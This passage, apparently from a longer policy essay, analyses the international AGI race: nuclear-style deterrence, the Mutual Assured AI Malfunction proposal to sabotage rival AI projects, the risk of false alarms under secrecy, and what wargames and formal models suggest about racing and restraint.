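Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the cost of the attempt. If I is 1 and D is 100, an attacker with a 90 per cent chance of success needs a prize worth about 12 to justify the attempt, while one with a 10 per cent chance needs a prize worth 910. Well-protected weapons therefore deter attack, and each side is safe while it waits. In the AI race, the paper assumes that whoever gets a controllable AGI first will dominate the other side completely, and that losing control of it would ruin both, so neither side is safe while it waits.

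*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents differing views on how much AGI would change. In it, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would let a state reliably destroy well-protected nuclear forces. The defender could use decoys, move its launchers at random and disconnect them from networks, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation. Even a near-perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed country that fell behind in AI would keep its best protection and have much less reason to attack.

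But Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent would feel the same pressure as one that was right. A state that refused to discuss its AI would find it hard to correct a rival's mistake.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states should restrain one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate through AI, the others would disrupt its project. They might start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to deter an "intelligence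 recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement.

A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would sabotage a rival's AI while the rival was still building it. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Most such sabotage would be preventive rather than preemptive, since no attack would be imminent.

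States have sabotaged weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. These cases are evidence that governments will use sabotage, but not that the threat of it deters, since all three targets continued their programmes.

MAIM is stable only if each side can see the other's projects and damage them. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to explain what would make them escalate, build data centres away from cities, avoid fortifying them heavily, and develop ways to inspect them. Israel did nearly the opposite at Dimona, where it built the reprocessing plant underground and misled American visitors. If a state treated its AI the same way, its rivals could take the concealment itself as a sign that it was trying to dominate them.

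### False alarms and missed warnings

Under MAIM, governments would watch a rival's chips, computing power, data centres and scientists. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold thinks these signs are too weak. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025 with a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones, partly because of better algorithms.

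Arnold describes two possible errors. The United States might see China stockpiling chips and sabotage Chinese data centres, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or the United States might overlook a new design that was about to give China superintelligence.

Opacity could make both errors more common. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival is making a bid for dominance. An intelligence service would detect 80 per cent of such bids, but would also raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. When it raises an alarm, the chance that the alarm is correct is:

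(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 30 per cent

If secrecy cuts the detection rate to 60 per cent and doubles the false alarm rate to 20 per cent, the service misses twice as many real bids, and only 14 per cent of its alarms are correct.

A cautious government might ignore such unreliable alarms, in which case opacity would protect the programme. But if falling under a rival's domination would be ten times as harmful to the government as launching an attack that was certain to work, attacking would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a real bid for domination exceeded 10 per cent, so an alarm with a 14 per cent chance of being correct would be enough to justify it.

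Arnold adds that each side may attack because it expects the other to attack first. Spying could increase this risk, since an agent who copies files to monitor a programme looks much like one who is stealing its methods. A state that feared sabotage would also have good reason to spread false information understating its progress. A rival that found out would be less likely to believe later reassurances, even true ones.

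### The critics and the replies

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a determined state would have little to lose by ignoring a rival's threat to destroy its AI project, since giving up the project would leave it about as badly off. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow the state down, make it spend money on protection, and steer it away from the riskiest research. That may be true, but these benefits are more modest than deterrence.

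In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford questions whether one country could gain a decisive lead, since China and the United States are probably only months apart. His colleague Oscar Delaney raises the same objection. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage.

David Abecassis objects instead, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, that the red lines are unclear and rivals could not monitor them. He also thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, and that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. Mueller agrees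 that vague threats have an advantage, because an opponent can safely go up to a precise red line.

Hendrycks and Khoja defend keeping a rival unsure exactly when sabotage would begin, but they want everyone to know what AI everyone else is building. They warn that an "opaque, heavily hardened race" would invite panic.

MAIM's defenders reply to complaints about poor visibility that it makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. I find this their least convincing reply. Governments would make mistakes either way, but under MAIM they would already have sabotage plans ready. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a related worry. If AI projects became well protected against hacking and covert sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, so the milder responses might disappear as the stakes rose.

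Critics have since proposed alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience, so that an attack on a country's AI industry would achieve too little to be worth launching. This conflicts with MAIM, which requires projects to stay vulnerable. Resilience does not require opacity, since a state could openly describe its spare data centres. It should work well against a rival that thinks it could survive falling behind, but a rival that thinks it could not might attack before the protection was in place.

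### How AI differs from a nuclear weapon

Without a clear threshold like a nuclear test, rivals may not agree on what would justify an attack. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers disagreed about whether red lines for autonomous AI research would work. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the feared intelligence explosion. A rival might therefore attack over a step that the developer considered routine.

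Rapid change could mean that an attack comes too late to keep the programme from reaching the stage leaders wanted to prevent. But it can also make waiting less frightening, since a country that is behind may catch up within months.

A trained AI model is a set of numbers that a thief can copy, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) warns that skilled foreign agencies may be able to steal one despite strict security. Theft gives a rival an alternative to attacking. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, and concentrate on stealing the research and making better use of it. In that case, opacity would make spying more valuable without deterring or provoking an attack. An attack would also achieve less if the developer had another copy of the model elsewhere, though the developer would still need chips to run it.

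A state that wanted its AI to deter rivals would eventually have to give them some reason to believe in its abilities. A nuclear test does this without making the bomb less useful, but if a state showed that its AI could break into a rival's power grid, the rival would look for the flaw and repair it. The state could prove that it had broken a cipher, without revealing the method, by decrypting a message of its rival's choosing, but the rival would then change ciphers. Anthropic and OpenAI faced a similar problem in December 2026, when their warning about weaknesses in cryptography also gave everyone a reason to replace it. Publishing solutions to hard scientific problems would be safer. It would show general ability, though a rival would still have to guess what the system could do in a war.

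Most AI also has civilian uses. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe write in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors could not tell them apart without seeing military and commercial secrets. This overlap might discourage an attack, since bombing a data centre could also shut down ordinary businesses. But it can also make innocent commercial growth look threatening. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems recognisable, for example by using distinct hardware. A state committed to opacity would have little reason to join.

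Israel's leaders knew what weapons they had, but a government that was unsure of its own AI's capabilities could exaggerate them unintentionally, or honestly reassure a rival and turn out to be wrong.

### When doubt might still protect a state

The case for opacity is strongest for AI that a state can already use. Fearon notes that a military cannot be confident in a complicated operation if it suspects that an enemy has broken into its computer systems. A state with AI that is good at hacking could create this doubt without announcing that it has the AI. Like an undeclared nuclear arsenal, such AI might make a rival hesitate to start a war, and the rival could not easily eliminate it by bombing one building.

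Fearon calls this a possible "mild force for peace" if both sides have the same doubts. One-sided doubt could be dangerous. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

Silence can also spare a rival from having to respond in public. If China announced that it had superintelligence, an American president would face immediate demands to act, but could more easily ignore a rumour. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival, though he notes that companies have strong commercial reasons to oversell it. However, the case for silence here rests largely on the example of Arab governments that found Israel's silence convenient and could do little about its arsenal anyway. China and the United States could each do a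 good deal about the other's AI.

Sarah Kreps, another political scientist, thinks a long period of doubt before AGI is the most dangerous part of the race. She would prefer fast progress with enough transparency for governments to follow each other's test results and computing power. She cites the crises between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other. But those crises had many other causes, and both countries openly had the bomb for most of the period. Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it leads developers to cut corners on safety.

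### Could a weaker state use AI to get help?

A weaker state could conceivably use AI for catalytic deterrence by threatening to publish a dangerous model unless a stronger power came to its aid, much as South Africa planned to reveal or test a bomb.

Threatening to publish a model would be easier in some ways than South Africa's plan. The stronger power could test the model itself, without needing a demonstration like a nuclear explosion in the desert. The threat would also be urgent, because publishing a model takes little time and is almost impossible to undo.

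But a state that handed over its model for testing would be giving away a copy. If the stronger power already had a better model, it might not care. If the model was dangerous enough to matter, for instance by helping terrorists make a biological weapon, the stronger power could sabotage the project or cut off its supply of chips. South Africa's plan depended on Washington preferring to help rather than punish it, and I think an AI version would probably fail because the stronger power would prefer to punish. This is speculation, since no state is known to have tried it.

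### What games and models have tested

In the exercise Intelligence Rising, players take the roles of governments and technology companies racing towards advanced AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". *The Manhattan Trap* cites the same game but says this happens "regularly". Either way, players find such an attack a natural move. However, they face no real consequences for it, and the designers built the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks.

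A RAND exercise comes closer to the problem of opacity. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, told participants advising the US president that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and later that an American company claimed to have reached it already. The participants had to judge whether to believe either claim. Over six runs, those who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which supports Mueller's point about beliefs. But every run used the same scenario, so the exercise did not test whether better information about China would have calmed anyone.

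*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a more controlled test, in which people repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, riskier development. Falling behind led them to take more risks. The experiment is evidence about individuals, who could race but not attack. It also doesn't settle how secrecy would affect rivals, because a competitor that cannot see it is behind may stay calm or assume the worst.

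The formal models mostly show how conflict follows from particular assumptions:

- Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that China and the United States would both gain most growth from cooperating, but that in a one-off game each does better by sabotaging the other. The possibility of new "wonder weapons" or preemptive strikes makes this worse, while shared risks, such as losing control of AI, can make cooperation possible.
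- RAND has also published a model in which each country decides whether to accelerate by weighing the advantage it expects from being first against the risks it perceives.
- *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and finds that self-interest can favour a moratorium. Uncertainty helps because the leader can no longer be sure of winning. But the uncertainty is about whether superintelligence is possible, and not about what a rival is hiding.

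*Racing to Ruin* (2026) deals with hidden behaviour more directly, although its competitors are companies. When the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each company would stop if its rivals did. If they cannot reliably see who has stopped, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the others will give up first. The same could happen between states. A state that secretly halted its AI programme would not reassure its rivals, just as Iraq gained nothing in 2003 from having got rid of weapons that the United States still believed it had.
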